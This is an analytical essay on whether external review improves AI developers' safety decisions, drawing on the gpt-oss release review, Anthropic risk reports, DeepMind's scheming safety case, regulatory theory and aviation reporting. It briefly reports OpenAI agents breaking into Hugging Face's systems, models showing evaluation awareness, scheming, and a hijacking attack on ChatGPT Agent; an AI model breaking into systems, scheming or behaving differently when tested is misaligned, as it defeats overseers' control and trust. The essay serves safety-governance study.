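# Whether external accountability review improves AI developers' safety decisions

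## What external review of AI safety decisions is, and how a better decision can be recognised

A safety decision is a developer's choice about training, internal use, safeguards or release that affects the risk of serious harm. Companies that build large AI models must decide whether each new model is safe enough to continue training, to use internally, or to release to the public. The harms that worry developers most include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and models that act against the intentions of the people running them.

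AI developers increasingly let outsiders review their safety decisions. In an external review, people outside the company examine the developer's safety reasoning and evidence. This is one form of accountability, which means being expected to justify one's decisions to someone who can respond with approval, criticism or a penalty. It is hard to tell whether external review improves safety decisions, partly because a better decision is hard to recognise when the harm in question is a catastrophe that has not happened.

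METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is also one of the most active reviewers. In November 2026, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disputes how independent the four will be. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, also test models.

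### One decision from start to finish

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) anyone can download. OpenAI could not withdraw the model after releasing it. The decision is a good example because both OpenAI and one of its reviewers published accounts of it.

OpenAI first tested the model against its Preparedness Framework, the company policy on severe risks, which sets danger levels for what a model can do. A model counts as "High" in biology if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The model as built fell short of that level. But an attacker who has the weights can train the model further, so OpenAI's researchers simulated this by rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests, training it to browse the web and giving it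 expert data relevant to biological risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions, but none reached the 42% scored by the median scientist with a doctorate on 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols.

Before the release, the biosecurity group SecureBio ran its own tests on the altered model, and three outside reviewers (SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined OpenAI's method. The reviewers read an early draft of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), questioned its authors for an hour and made 22 recommendations, 11 of which OpenAI acted on. METR (2025) recounts that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

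OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the testing and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August and published a model card the same day that summarised the recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting others. After publication, anyone could check the reasoning against the reported scores. METR published its own account in October, after OpenAI had approved the text.

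The 14-day limit is a small example of bounded rationality, which means that people and firms have limited attention, knowledge and time, so they rely on shortcuts and settle for good enough. OpenAI could not try every way of altering the model, so it had to choose which attacks to simulate and when to stop. Those choices shaped the conclusion as much as the scores did.

### The written argument

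In many dangerous industries, reviewers assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe enough.

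The argument for gpt-oss follows this structure closely. Its objective was that the model stay below "High" in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that even a well-equipped attacker could not train the model to reach that level, and offered the scores of the altered versions as evidence. The argument's scope is important and easy to overlook. METR notes that a biology start-up that did major retraining and then shared the new weights would fall outside the threat OpenAI had considered.

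A risk report has a similar purpose. It is a developer's own written assessment of the risks its models pose, and may cover several models at once. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months instead of one per release. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for gaps in it, usually with some informal outside feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve the report and make the resulting decisions about development and release. They pass the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

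Formal external review starts late in this sequence. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so by default they comment after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it wants the external review to come before the board's. It commits to a full review only when the Trust asks for one, or when the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

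### Review, testing and compliance checks

Much outside scrutiny of AI is testing, in which outsiders use the model themselves and produce new evidence about it, though newspapers and company announcements tend to group it with every other kind of scrutiny. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff found two security flaws that year in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. They combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The testers did not need to read OpenAI's argument that the product was safe to do this.

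A reviewer judges whether the evidence, whoever gathered it, supports the developer's conclusion. In a methodology review, such as the one for gpt-oss, external reviewers assess how a developer ran its tests but do not repeat them. One practical reason for choosing this approach for gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), was that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the computing infrastructure and skill to run such large experiments. However, reviewers then depend on what the developer shows them.

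Compliance checks are a different kind of review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy, and the policy states that this check does not extend to "substantive outcomes". A company can pass and still release a dangerous model, because the policy itself may set the wrong threshold for danger. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that a developer that bases its safety case on having followed its policy must also show why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

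In practice, these categories overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information would both verify a developer's safety claims and measure its practices against standards. A reviewer ordinarily responds to the developer's risk assessment, but METR wrote its own for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covering AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

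### Why outcomes cannot grade these decisions

Comparing how often reviewed and unreviewed models cause disasters would reveal very little about whether review helps, because disasters are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each careless release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and each careful release has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A company that makes 100 careless releases still has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 99% for a company that makes 100 careful ones. A record of 100 releases without a catastrophe is therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a careful company as for a careless one. That ratio would reach 10 only after about 2,600 releases without a catastrophe.

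Stricter targets are even harder to verify. In a sketch of what a safety case might look like, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a system stays below that rate would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

Smaller accidents are more frequent and provide some evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. But such accidents expose only the weaknesses that cause visible trouble. Even a known outcome can mislead about a single decision, because a reckless release may do no harm and a danger nobody could have foreseen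 may make a careful one end badly.

### Four yardsticks

That leaves the decision itself as the thing to grade. Four questions are usable with the kind of records that developers and reviewers publish:

1. Did the developer seek the relevant evidence, including evidence that could count against its plans?
2. Does the developer's stated confidence match the evidence?
3. Could a finding have changed the decision?
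4. Did a finding change it?

All four rest on the assumption that companies which decide in this way will misjudge dangers less often over many decisions. This is reasonable, though nobody has the accident statistics to prove it for AI.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss does fairly well on seeking evidence. OpenAI tested the model it was about to publish, which refuses many dangerous requests, and also tested altered versions because attackers would make them. Under this criterion, a decision gets credit for tests that look for problems where they are most likely to be found, and no credit for easy tests, however many there are.

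A reviewer can fault a developer's confidence in a conclusion even when the conclusion is correct. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research at "very low", relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the key question asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest available answer was a probability below 50%, which could mean 1% or 45%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. Test results can also be weak grounds for confidence when a model shows evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, because its good behaviour in the test may be misleading. Six days after releasing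 GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Whether a finding could have changed the decision depends largely on when the review took place and whether the developer had set a threshold in advance. METR began its formal review of the Anthropic report on 6 March 2026, after Opus 4.6 had been released, so its findings could not have prevented that release, although they could still have influenced later safeguards, later models or the report itself. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for "High" biological capability but did not share them. Without knowing such thresholds, an outsider cannot tell whether any score would have stopped a release.

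The last question is the easiest to misuse. Astra's path to release did change: OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the top danger level in its framework, for cybersecurity, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. But in that account, the change resulted from OpenAI's own evaluations and the Hugging Face break-in, so the delay is not evidence for external review. Crediting a reviewer requires some idea of what the company would have done without the review. Edits to a document are weaker evidence than a postponed release or an added safeguard. A reviewer should leave a sound decision alone, so a single unchanged decision proves little. A long run of unchanged decisions, some of them based on weak evidence, would be much stronger evidence that the review was ineffective.

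### Better reasoning or fear of consequences

Review could improve decisions in two ways. On the reasoning view, it helps mainly by improving what decision makers know and how they think, because it leads developers to gather, share and test information they would otherwise have missed. On the deterrence view, it helps mainly because bad findings have damaging consequences, which discourages carelessness and overstatement. On the sceptical view, review usually leaves decisions unchanged or makes them worse.

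The gpt-oss review shows how hard it can be to tell these apart using a single case. After reviewers pressed the point, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory protocols to its simulated attack. Its researchers may not have thought of this or seen how much it mattered, or perhaps they would have skipped the extra work if they hadn't expected to explain publicly why they rejected each recommendation. A sceptic would point out that OpenAI published the weights anyway, and that nobody had asked the reviewers whether it should.

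## The view that review helps developers reason better

On the reasoning view, many bad safety decisions come from honest people who missed something. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. He used the word "satisficing" for looking at a few options and settling for one that is good enough.

Satisficing, or settling for the first option that seems good enough, usually works. It fails when something important lies outside the few options and facts that people thought to examine. They may not notice the failure, because they habitually assume there is nothing to find elsewhere. If AI developers go wrong in this way, an outsider can help by examining other options and facts, even when everyone at the company wants to be careful.

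### How efficient companies lose sight of risk

Bamberger (2006), a law professor, applied Simon's idea to companies in *Regulation as Delegation*. He was writing about American regulations that set a broad goal, such as keeping customers' data secure, and let each company decide how to meet it. AI developers that write their own safety policies have at least as much freedom. Bamberger argued that the habits that make a company efficient can also hide the risks that regulators most want it to find.

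Because one person can only understand so much, companies divide up the work. Each employee masters a small part and passes summaries upwards. This works well for information that is easy to write down, comes up regularly and concerns the company's main business. An early, tentative warning about an unfamiliar danger has none of these features. People at every level of management also tend to pass on what fits their existing beliefs. Even if nobody lies, the doubt may have disappeared by the time a summary reaches an executive.

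Routines are also a problem, because staff match a new situation to a familiar one, apply the rule that worked last time and look for the information that rule calls for. Once they have publicly committed to an optimistic view, they tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for it.

Bamberger's best example is the Nut Island sewage plant in Boston Harbor, whose crew was hardworking, close-knit and popular with management. Managers wanted the plant to keep running within its budget, and the crew found ways to do that. When the pumps wore out, they used more oil, which probably ended up in the harbour. When too much grit threatened to choke the tanks, they limited the inflow, so untreated sewage went straight into the harbour. Nobody recorded this as an overflow, because the sewage had never entered the plant. The crew learned constantly, but only how to keep the plant running, and did not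 ask whether their methods still served its purpose.

A threat of punishment would have done little here, because it deters people who know they are doing something wrong. A former finance chief who helped to restructure a company after a fraud conviction told Bamberger that "no one ever thinks they work at a company where bad things happen". Bamberger also cites research suggesting that aggressive monitoring can make people less willing to share what they know. He offers his proposals as a supplement to penalties.

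Bamberger explains how careful people can fail, but not how often they do. He takes his cases from known failures, and the same division of labour exists in companies that handle risk well. He acknowledges that most corporate behaviour does not end in disaster, and he attributes this to companies learning, often through contact with outsiders.

### Bamberger's three remedies

Bamberger calls his first remedy "attention regulation", which means making a named, powerful person think about a particular risk at set times and explain their conclusions. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Under section 404 of the Act, executives must publish and vouch for a yearly assessment of their company's controls over financial reporting. An auditor with 30 years' experience said nothing else had changed management's behaviour as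 much. Before the Act, he had often struggled even to get a meeting with a chief executive.

The second remedy is to bring in outsiders who cooperate with the company but keep their own ways of thinking. The Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, surveyed staff at a large defence contractor that met its formal legal requirements. It found that 56% of employees had seen something they feared was misconduct or another compliance problem, but comparatively few had reported it. Employees trusted their colleagues but doubted that supervisors would take a complaint seriously. Management had no routine that would have revealed this, whereas the centre had a standard set of questions and results from other companies for comparison.

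Outsiders can lose this advantage if they work closely with a company for too long. Bamberger cites a study of more than 4,500 stock analysts, which found that they became more optimistic about a company the longer they covered it. Analysts at firms that also sold investment banking services, and so had a financial reason to flatter clients, were less optimistic than those at firms that only traded shares. He concludes that shared thinking may have done more harm than conflicts of interest, and sees merit in making companies change their auditors regularly.

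Third, Bamberger wants regulators to act partly as educators. They would stay in regular contact with compliance officers inside companies, so that both sides keep revising their idea of good practice. A regulator that only publishes a detailed checklist encourages companies to comply mechanically. This is the least developed of the three proposals, and Bamberger says it needs more research.

Bamberger also offers some early evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley. Among companies that reported flawed controls after the section 404 deadline, 94% had certified the same controls as effective in the previous quarter. This fits well with the view that review improves reasoning, because the flaws had presumably been there all along and were found when somebody had to look for them properly. But section 404 also required an outside auditor to check the executives' assessment, and the government was publicising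 prosecutions at the time, so fear may explain part of the change. The figure covers only companies that reported a flaw, so it does not measure how many flaws the process missed. Bamberger cites one estimate that put the total cost to American companies at $35 billion, but he does not judge whether the benefits were worth it.

### Which reviewers improve decisions

Some kinds of review make thinking worse. In *The Psychology of Accountability and Political Review of Agency Rules*, Seidenfeld (2001) tried to work out which kinds help US government agencies that regulate matters such as pollution and workplace safety. Their staff are experts, and Seidenfeld notes that experts are especially prone to overconfidence in their predictions.

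Drawing on laboratory studies of people who had to justify their decisions, he argues that review improves a decision under four conditions:

- **The staff know about the review before they commit themselves.** People who learn of it later put their effort into defending what they have already chosen.
- **They accept that the reviewer has a good reason to ask.** Otherwise they may do careless work, or dig in if they think that the reviewer wants to change their values.
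- **The reviewer judges how they reached the decision.** A reviewer who cares only about the conclusion encourages them to justify it after the fact.
- **They do not know which conclusion the reviewer would prefer.** If they know, they can move towards that conclusion without thinking any harder.

Seidenfeld compared several reviewers of agency rules against these conditions. Under "hard look" review, judges check whether an agency considered the evidence and alternatives and gave good reasons for its choice. The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House, reviews the agency's estimates of costs and benefits. Congressional committees hold hearings and can threaten an agency's budget. Since 1996, Congress has also been able to overturn new rules by a fast-track vote.

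| Reviewer | Do staff expect review early? | Do they accept it as legitimate? | Does it focus on reasoning? | Are the reviewer's preferences unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes | Yes | Largely | Largely |
| White House budget office | Usually, for costly rules | Not always | Officially | Partly |
| Congressional committees | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Fast-track vote | Rarely | Yes | No | Partly |

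Of the political reviewers, the budget office comes closest. Agency staff rarely know which official will read their analysis, but they can guess that the official will worry about cost, which gives them a reason to propose a cheaper rule even if it isn't the best one. Committee members usually have well-known views and care mainly about the result. The fast-track vote is too rare to have much influence. In the procedure's first three years, agencies issued more than 15,000 rules, and members of Congress introduced motions against only six.

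Seidenfeld argues that court review can improve agencies' reasoning in a companion article, *Cognitive Loafing, Social Conformity, and Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2002). Agencies know from the start that someone may challenge a major rule in court, and they usually write it without knowing which judges would hear the case. The judges are supposed to ask whether the agency reasoned properly, even if they would have chosen differently. In a leading case from 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against a road safety agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had decided that the automatic belts would not work well, but it had not considered the obvious option of requiring airbags alone. The Court could identify that omission without deciding which rule was best.

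This account is slightly oversimplified, because judges have political views and agencies can sometimes guess them. Seidenfeld accepts that court review is partly about outcomes in practice, but he claims that courts meet the four conditions much better than politicians do.

The condition about unknown preferences is awkward to apply to AI developers. If a developer sets a danger threshold in advance, it is easier to tell whether a finding could change its decision. But a reviewer who announces exactly what will pass lets the developer work toward that standard. To avoid this, the developer can commit to what it will do at a given level of danger while the reviewer remains free to choose the questions. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that AI auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has picked.

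### Does careful review take too long?

Even Seidenfeld accepts that hard look review burdens agencies. They must gather and analyse more information, rules take longer, and some agencies avoid making formal rules at all. Lawyers call this "ossification", a complaint Seidenfeld had already addressed in *Demystifying Deossification* (1997). According to figures he cites, the US workplace safety agency took an average of ten years to issue a health or safety standard, and the environmental agency took about three years to issue a rule. Court review is only one cause of these delays, but delays that long would make any review useless to a company that releases several models a year.

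*Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) presents a harsher version of the objection, in which agencies waste time and money on impenetrable explanations, the companies they regulate have an incentive to bloat the process, and courts sometimes strike down reasonable rules. It proposes letting agencies defend a rule in court with reasons they did not give when they adopted it.

Letting an agency find its reasons later would save work, but it would also remove much of what Seidenfeld values, because the agency would have less need to examine its reasons before it decides. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the extra work improves the decision and how much only protects it from attack. A 1,000-page explanation could do either. Seidenfeld's argument implies that the useful part is the work staff do while they could still change their minds. Reviewers of an AI model could concentrate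 on that part by asking a few hard questions early.

*A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) offers a rival explanation of why demanding review might help. Judges often know less than the agencies they review. In this theory, an agency is more likely to put in the work of a thorough explanation for a rule that it believes to be valuable, so a judge could learn something from the agency's effort without following every detail. If this is the main benefit of review, reducing the effort it requires could weaken that benefit. The theory also applies poorly to AI companies, which may be willing to produce a long safety document because a release is profitable, whether or not it is safe.

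### How a review can improve a decision

According to the reasoning view, review can help before a reviewer reads anything, because staff who expect questions they cannot predict have a reason to look for weaknesses in their own argument. For example, a team may have tested a model against five kinds of attack and be about to write up the results. If the team members know that an outside expert will ask why they chose those five, they may notice that they left out the most obvious sixth, and they can test it while the result can still affect the decision. This benefit is easy to overlook and hard to prove because it will not appear in the reviewer's report.

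A good question from a reviewer makes the developer look for something it had no reason to look for before. Buhl and colleagues argue from experience in other industries that a capable review body is essential, because errors and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) can otherwise distort a safety case.

One example is the review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and enough awareness of its own situation to do this, and its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers questioned whether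 severe harm requires so much stealth.

DeepMind had assumed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph in support of this. They looked for counterexamples and found two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without any stealth.

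CrowdStrike is a stronger counterexample than Knight Capital. The reviewers counted a financial loss as severe if it exceeded $1 billion. CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, while Knight Capital's loss was below the threshold. Both were also accidents, and a model trying to cause harm might behave in ways that people would notice. Even so, DeepMind's assumption was too broad as written, and the reviewers needed only public information to show it.

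Developers and reviewers also need to share what they know with each other. Developers know how they built a model and where they plan to use it, while reviewers may know more about biology, cyberattacks or the practices of other companies. DeepMind's reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A short conversation could have settled these points and left more time to assess the argument.

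Sometimes a company's own staff already have the knowledge it needs. Bamberger describes a manufacturer in New Hampshire that agreed with the US environmental regulator to spend a fine on reducing pollution. To do this, the company involved its production engineers in environmental compliance for the first time. The engineers and compliance staff found that cleaning parts with a water-based system instead of Freon could save as much as $100,000 a year and reduce pollution. The idea came from the company's staff, but the settlement led them to work together.

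Finally, a review can leave a record that improves later decisions. The record needs to include the options the developer rejected and the assumptions behind its choice, so that the next team knows when to reconsider. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to expire when those conditions change. This is particularly important for arguments that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. DeepMind's reviewers point out that some of the abilities that would undermine its safety case also make a model more useful, so developers are trying to improve them. They recommend that such a safety case state what evidence would invalidate it.

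### What a reviewer's finding is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a finding can help, and when it cannot help at all. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model would cause a loss of 100, withholding a safe one would cause a loss of 10, and the other two outcomes would cause no loss. The expected loss is 5 from releasing the model (5% of 100) and 9.5 from withholding it (95% of 10), so the developer releases it. Withholding would become the better choice only if the chance that the model was unsafe rose above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

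Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be unsafe and 950 safe. A reviewer who flags 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would flag 30 of the unsafe models and 95 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 30 in 125 (24%) chance of being unsafe. That is well above the 9% threshold, so the developer should withhold every flagged model. It would still release 20 unsafe models, for a total loss of 2,000, and wrongly withhold 95 safe ones, for a total loss of 950. The average loss per model falls from 5 to 2.95.

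A reviewer who still flags 10% of safe models but catches fewer unsafe ones helps much less, as the table shows.

| Unsafe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is unsafe | Best response to a flag | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | n/a | n/a | 5.00 |
| 60% | 24% | Withhold | 2.95 |
| 20% | 9.5% | Withhold | 4.95 |
| 15% | 7.3% | Release anyway | 5.00 |

A reviewer who catches 20% of unsafe models saves only 0.05, which would probably not cover the cost of the review. Below the break-even point of 19%, the developer would do better to ignore the flags. At 15%, for example, a flagged model is still more likely to be unsafe than an unflagged one, but the developer would be right to release it anyway. The developer would also do better to ignore the flags if the reviewer who catches 60% of unsafe models also flagged 32% of safe ones.

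A finding has this kind of value only if it can change what the developer does, whether that means withholding a release or adding a better safeguard. Even an excellent review has no such value if the release has already happened or the company will go ahead with it whatever the reviewer finds. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether the company had used its safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. If it was research, their criticism could improve future safety cases but could not have improved that decision.

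An overconfident developer can also fail to benefit from a good review. Suppose the true chance that the model is unsafe is 5%, but the developer puts it at 1%. If the reviewer who catches 60% of unsafe models flagged this one, the developer would raise its estimate to only 5.7%. It would still release the model, so the true expected loss would stay at 5. To change this decision, the reviewer has to explain what the developer missed, so that the developer revises its original estimate as well as taking the flag into account.

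The calculation leaves out the work developers do because they expect a review. If preparing for a review led the developer to fix enough problems to cut the chance of an unsafe model from 5% to 4%, the expected loss would fall by 1 before the reviewer found anything. That is 20 times the saving from the reviewer who catches 20% of unsafe models.

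## The view that review works by threatening consequences

Developers may also prepare carefully for a review because they fear the consequences of a bad one. On the deterrence view, this fear is the main reason review improves safety decisions. The view assumes that a company can gain more from a risky release than it stands to lose, and that it knows things about its models that outsiders do not. It does not assume that AI companies are unusually dishonest.

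Both assumptions are plausible. A company that releases a model early gets customers, revenue and publicity, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The company also chooses which tests to run and which results to show. A reviewer who can only give advice has influence only if the company is willing to listen.

In the earlier calculation, a flagged model had a 24% chance of being unsafe, so a developer that bore the whole loss would withhold it. If only a tenth of the loss of 100 from an unsafe release fell on the developer, its expected loss would be 2.4 from releasing the model and still 7.6 from withholding it (76% of 10), so it would release the model. Better reasoning would not help, because the developer already understands the risk, but other people would bear most of the loss.

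### Findings that companies could ignore

The national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill describes several warnings and promises that did not prevent accidents. Bill Campbell, a former senior manager at Shell who had led a safety review, said the company ignored warnings he gave in 1999. In 2003 a gas leak on Shell's Brent Bravo platform killed two men. Shell denied that it operated at high levels of risk. In the United States, power companies that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash relied on a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

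Another of the commission's examples fits the deterrence view less well. In 2004 the American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. But the banks had bet their own money on those prices, so they already had a strong reason to assess the risk correctly. Their mistake supports the reasoning view at least as well as the deterrence view. The commission that cited the example was arguing that industries cannot police themselves without a regulator, so it had reason to pick cases in which self-policing failed.

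Legal powers do not help much if nobody uses them in time. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes a case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified a potential problem in the plant's feedwater system and recommended a third backup pump, but gave the owner time to study alternatives. A series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the whole system before the pump was in place.

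### Four sources of pressure

Regulators can impose legal penalties. The NRC can fine the owner of a nuclear plant, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences. An external reviewer usually has no such power, but a regulator can use a reviewer's finding as a starting point for an investigation.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on cleanup and paid $900 million to settle civil claims. Exxon introduced a new safety system in 1992, and the oil spill commission called the improvements Exxon later reported "impressive". But liability can be slow and uncertain. A jury awarded another $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court cut to $507.5 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so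 liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over.

Customers, investors and insurers can react much sooner. Early reports after the Deepwater Horizon blowout indicated that insurance premiums for deepwater rigs had risen by as much as 50%. But an industry-wide increase punishes careful companies along with careless ones. To charge careless companies more, an insurer has to know which ones they are, and an outside review can supply that information.

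Public embarrassment is the easiest penalty to impose, and often the only one available to a reviewer without legal powers. *Low-stakes accountability and public service turnarounds* (Elston and Wang, 2025) quotes the policy scholar Gwyn Bevan's argument that any system for measuring performance "needs to be designed to inflict reputational damage on poor performers". The threat depends on what the reviewer is allowed to publish. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval for its public account of the gpt-oss review.

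### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by overstating a model's safety, perhaps because it could release the model a few weeks earlier, and a reviewer has a 25% chance of catching the overstatement. The penalty would have to be at least 40 to cancel out the gain on average, since 25% of 40 is 10.

The more likely a reviewer is to catch the overstatement, the smaller the penalty needs to be. If the chance of catching it were 50%, a penalty of 20 would be enough, but at 10% it would have to be 100. The developer will also consider whether anyone will impose the penalty. If a regulator punished only half of the overstatements that reviewers caught, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 80.

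Now suppose a developer sincerely believes its safety argument but is wrong about 5% of its models, and extra tests would cut this to 2%. The reviewer again catches a quarter of the errors, and the penalty is still 40 because nobody can tell an honest error from a deliberate overstatement. The tests would reduce the developer's expected penalty from 0.5 to 0.2 per model, a saving of only 0.3. If they cost 1 per model, fear of the penalty would not be enough to make the developer run them.

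The same effort could be worth much more to everyone else. If each error caused a loss of 100, cutting the error rate by three percentage points would save 3 per model, ten times the developer's incentive. The penalty would have to be 400 for the incentive to equal that saving. But a developer that had made every effort would then still expect to pay 2 per model for honest mistakes, which is a good reason to avoid voluntary review.

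Deterrence can therefore make developers more careful, but its effect is weak where errors are rare. It works much better if the penalty is for skipping the work instead of for making the mistake. If the reviewer had a 25% chance of noticing that the developer had skipped the extra tests, and the penalty were 40, the expected penalty for skipping them would be 10 instead of 0.3. This is an argument for process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a decision. Its weakness is that a developer might run tests that look thorough but are unlikely to find anything.

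### What each view predicts

The deterrence and reasoning views often recommend the same review, but they predict different results.

| Question | Deterrence view | Reasoning view |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers improve most? | Those tempted to cut corners or overstate safety | Sincere ones that have missed something |
| Does private review work? | Only if someone who can impose a cost learns the result | Yes, and people may speak more freely |
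| What happens without penalties? | Most of the improvement disappears | Most of the improvement remains |
| Must a finding tell the developer something new? | No | Usually |

These predictions are hard to test because consequences come in many forms. A review with no fines may still embarrass a manager in front of the board. If such a review improves safety decisions, that counts against the idea that only formal penalties matter, but it does not show that people were thinking more clearly.

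### Why threats can make people hide information

The main objection to deterrence is that people who fear punishment stop disclosing problems. Suppose a developer finds a fault in its own model, and the reviewer has only a 25% chance of finding it unaided. If the penalty of 40 applies to any fault, however it comes to light, the developer faces a penalty of 40 for reporting this one and an expected penalty of 10 for hiding it. The penalty that discouraged overstatement now gives the developer a reason to stay silent, because hiding the fault lowers its expected penalty by 30.

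Fear may also damage thinking directly. Elston and Wang describe research in which organisations under threat restricted the flow of information and fell back on old habits, and a concern that high stakes lead managers to spend time on superficial fixes. However, they also cite a 2024 study that found no significant difference in opportunism between high-stakes and low-stakes systems.

One remedy is to make developers better off reporting faults than hiding them. In the example, the developer would be better off reporting the fault if the penalty for reported faults were below 10 or the penalty for hidden ones were above 160. American aviation has used the first approach, a lower penalty for reported faults, for 50 years.

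### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crash helped persuade the FAA to collect reports of mistakes and near misses before they led to accidents. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes why the agency's first reporting programme, begun in April 1975, failed. Pilots and air traffic controllers did not trust the FAA because it could punish them, and they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study.

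A year later, NASA took over the reports. Pilots and controllers report incidents on a form with a detachable strip that carries their name. NASA's analysts can phone for more details before they return the strip and delete anything else that identifies the people involved. NASA passes on names only in reports of crimes or accidents. In the original system, the FAA also waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in a reported incident, except in cases of serious misconduct.

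The number of reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over. NASA received more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000, and about 70% contained information about human error. One came from a pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had told him he could descend to 3,500 feet, but he asked about the minimum safe altitude and eventually learned it was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had already reported the same problem, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

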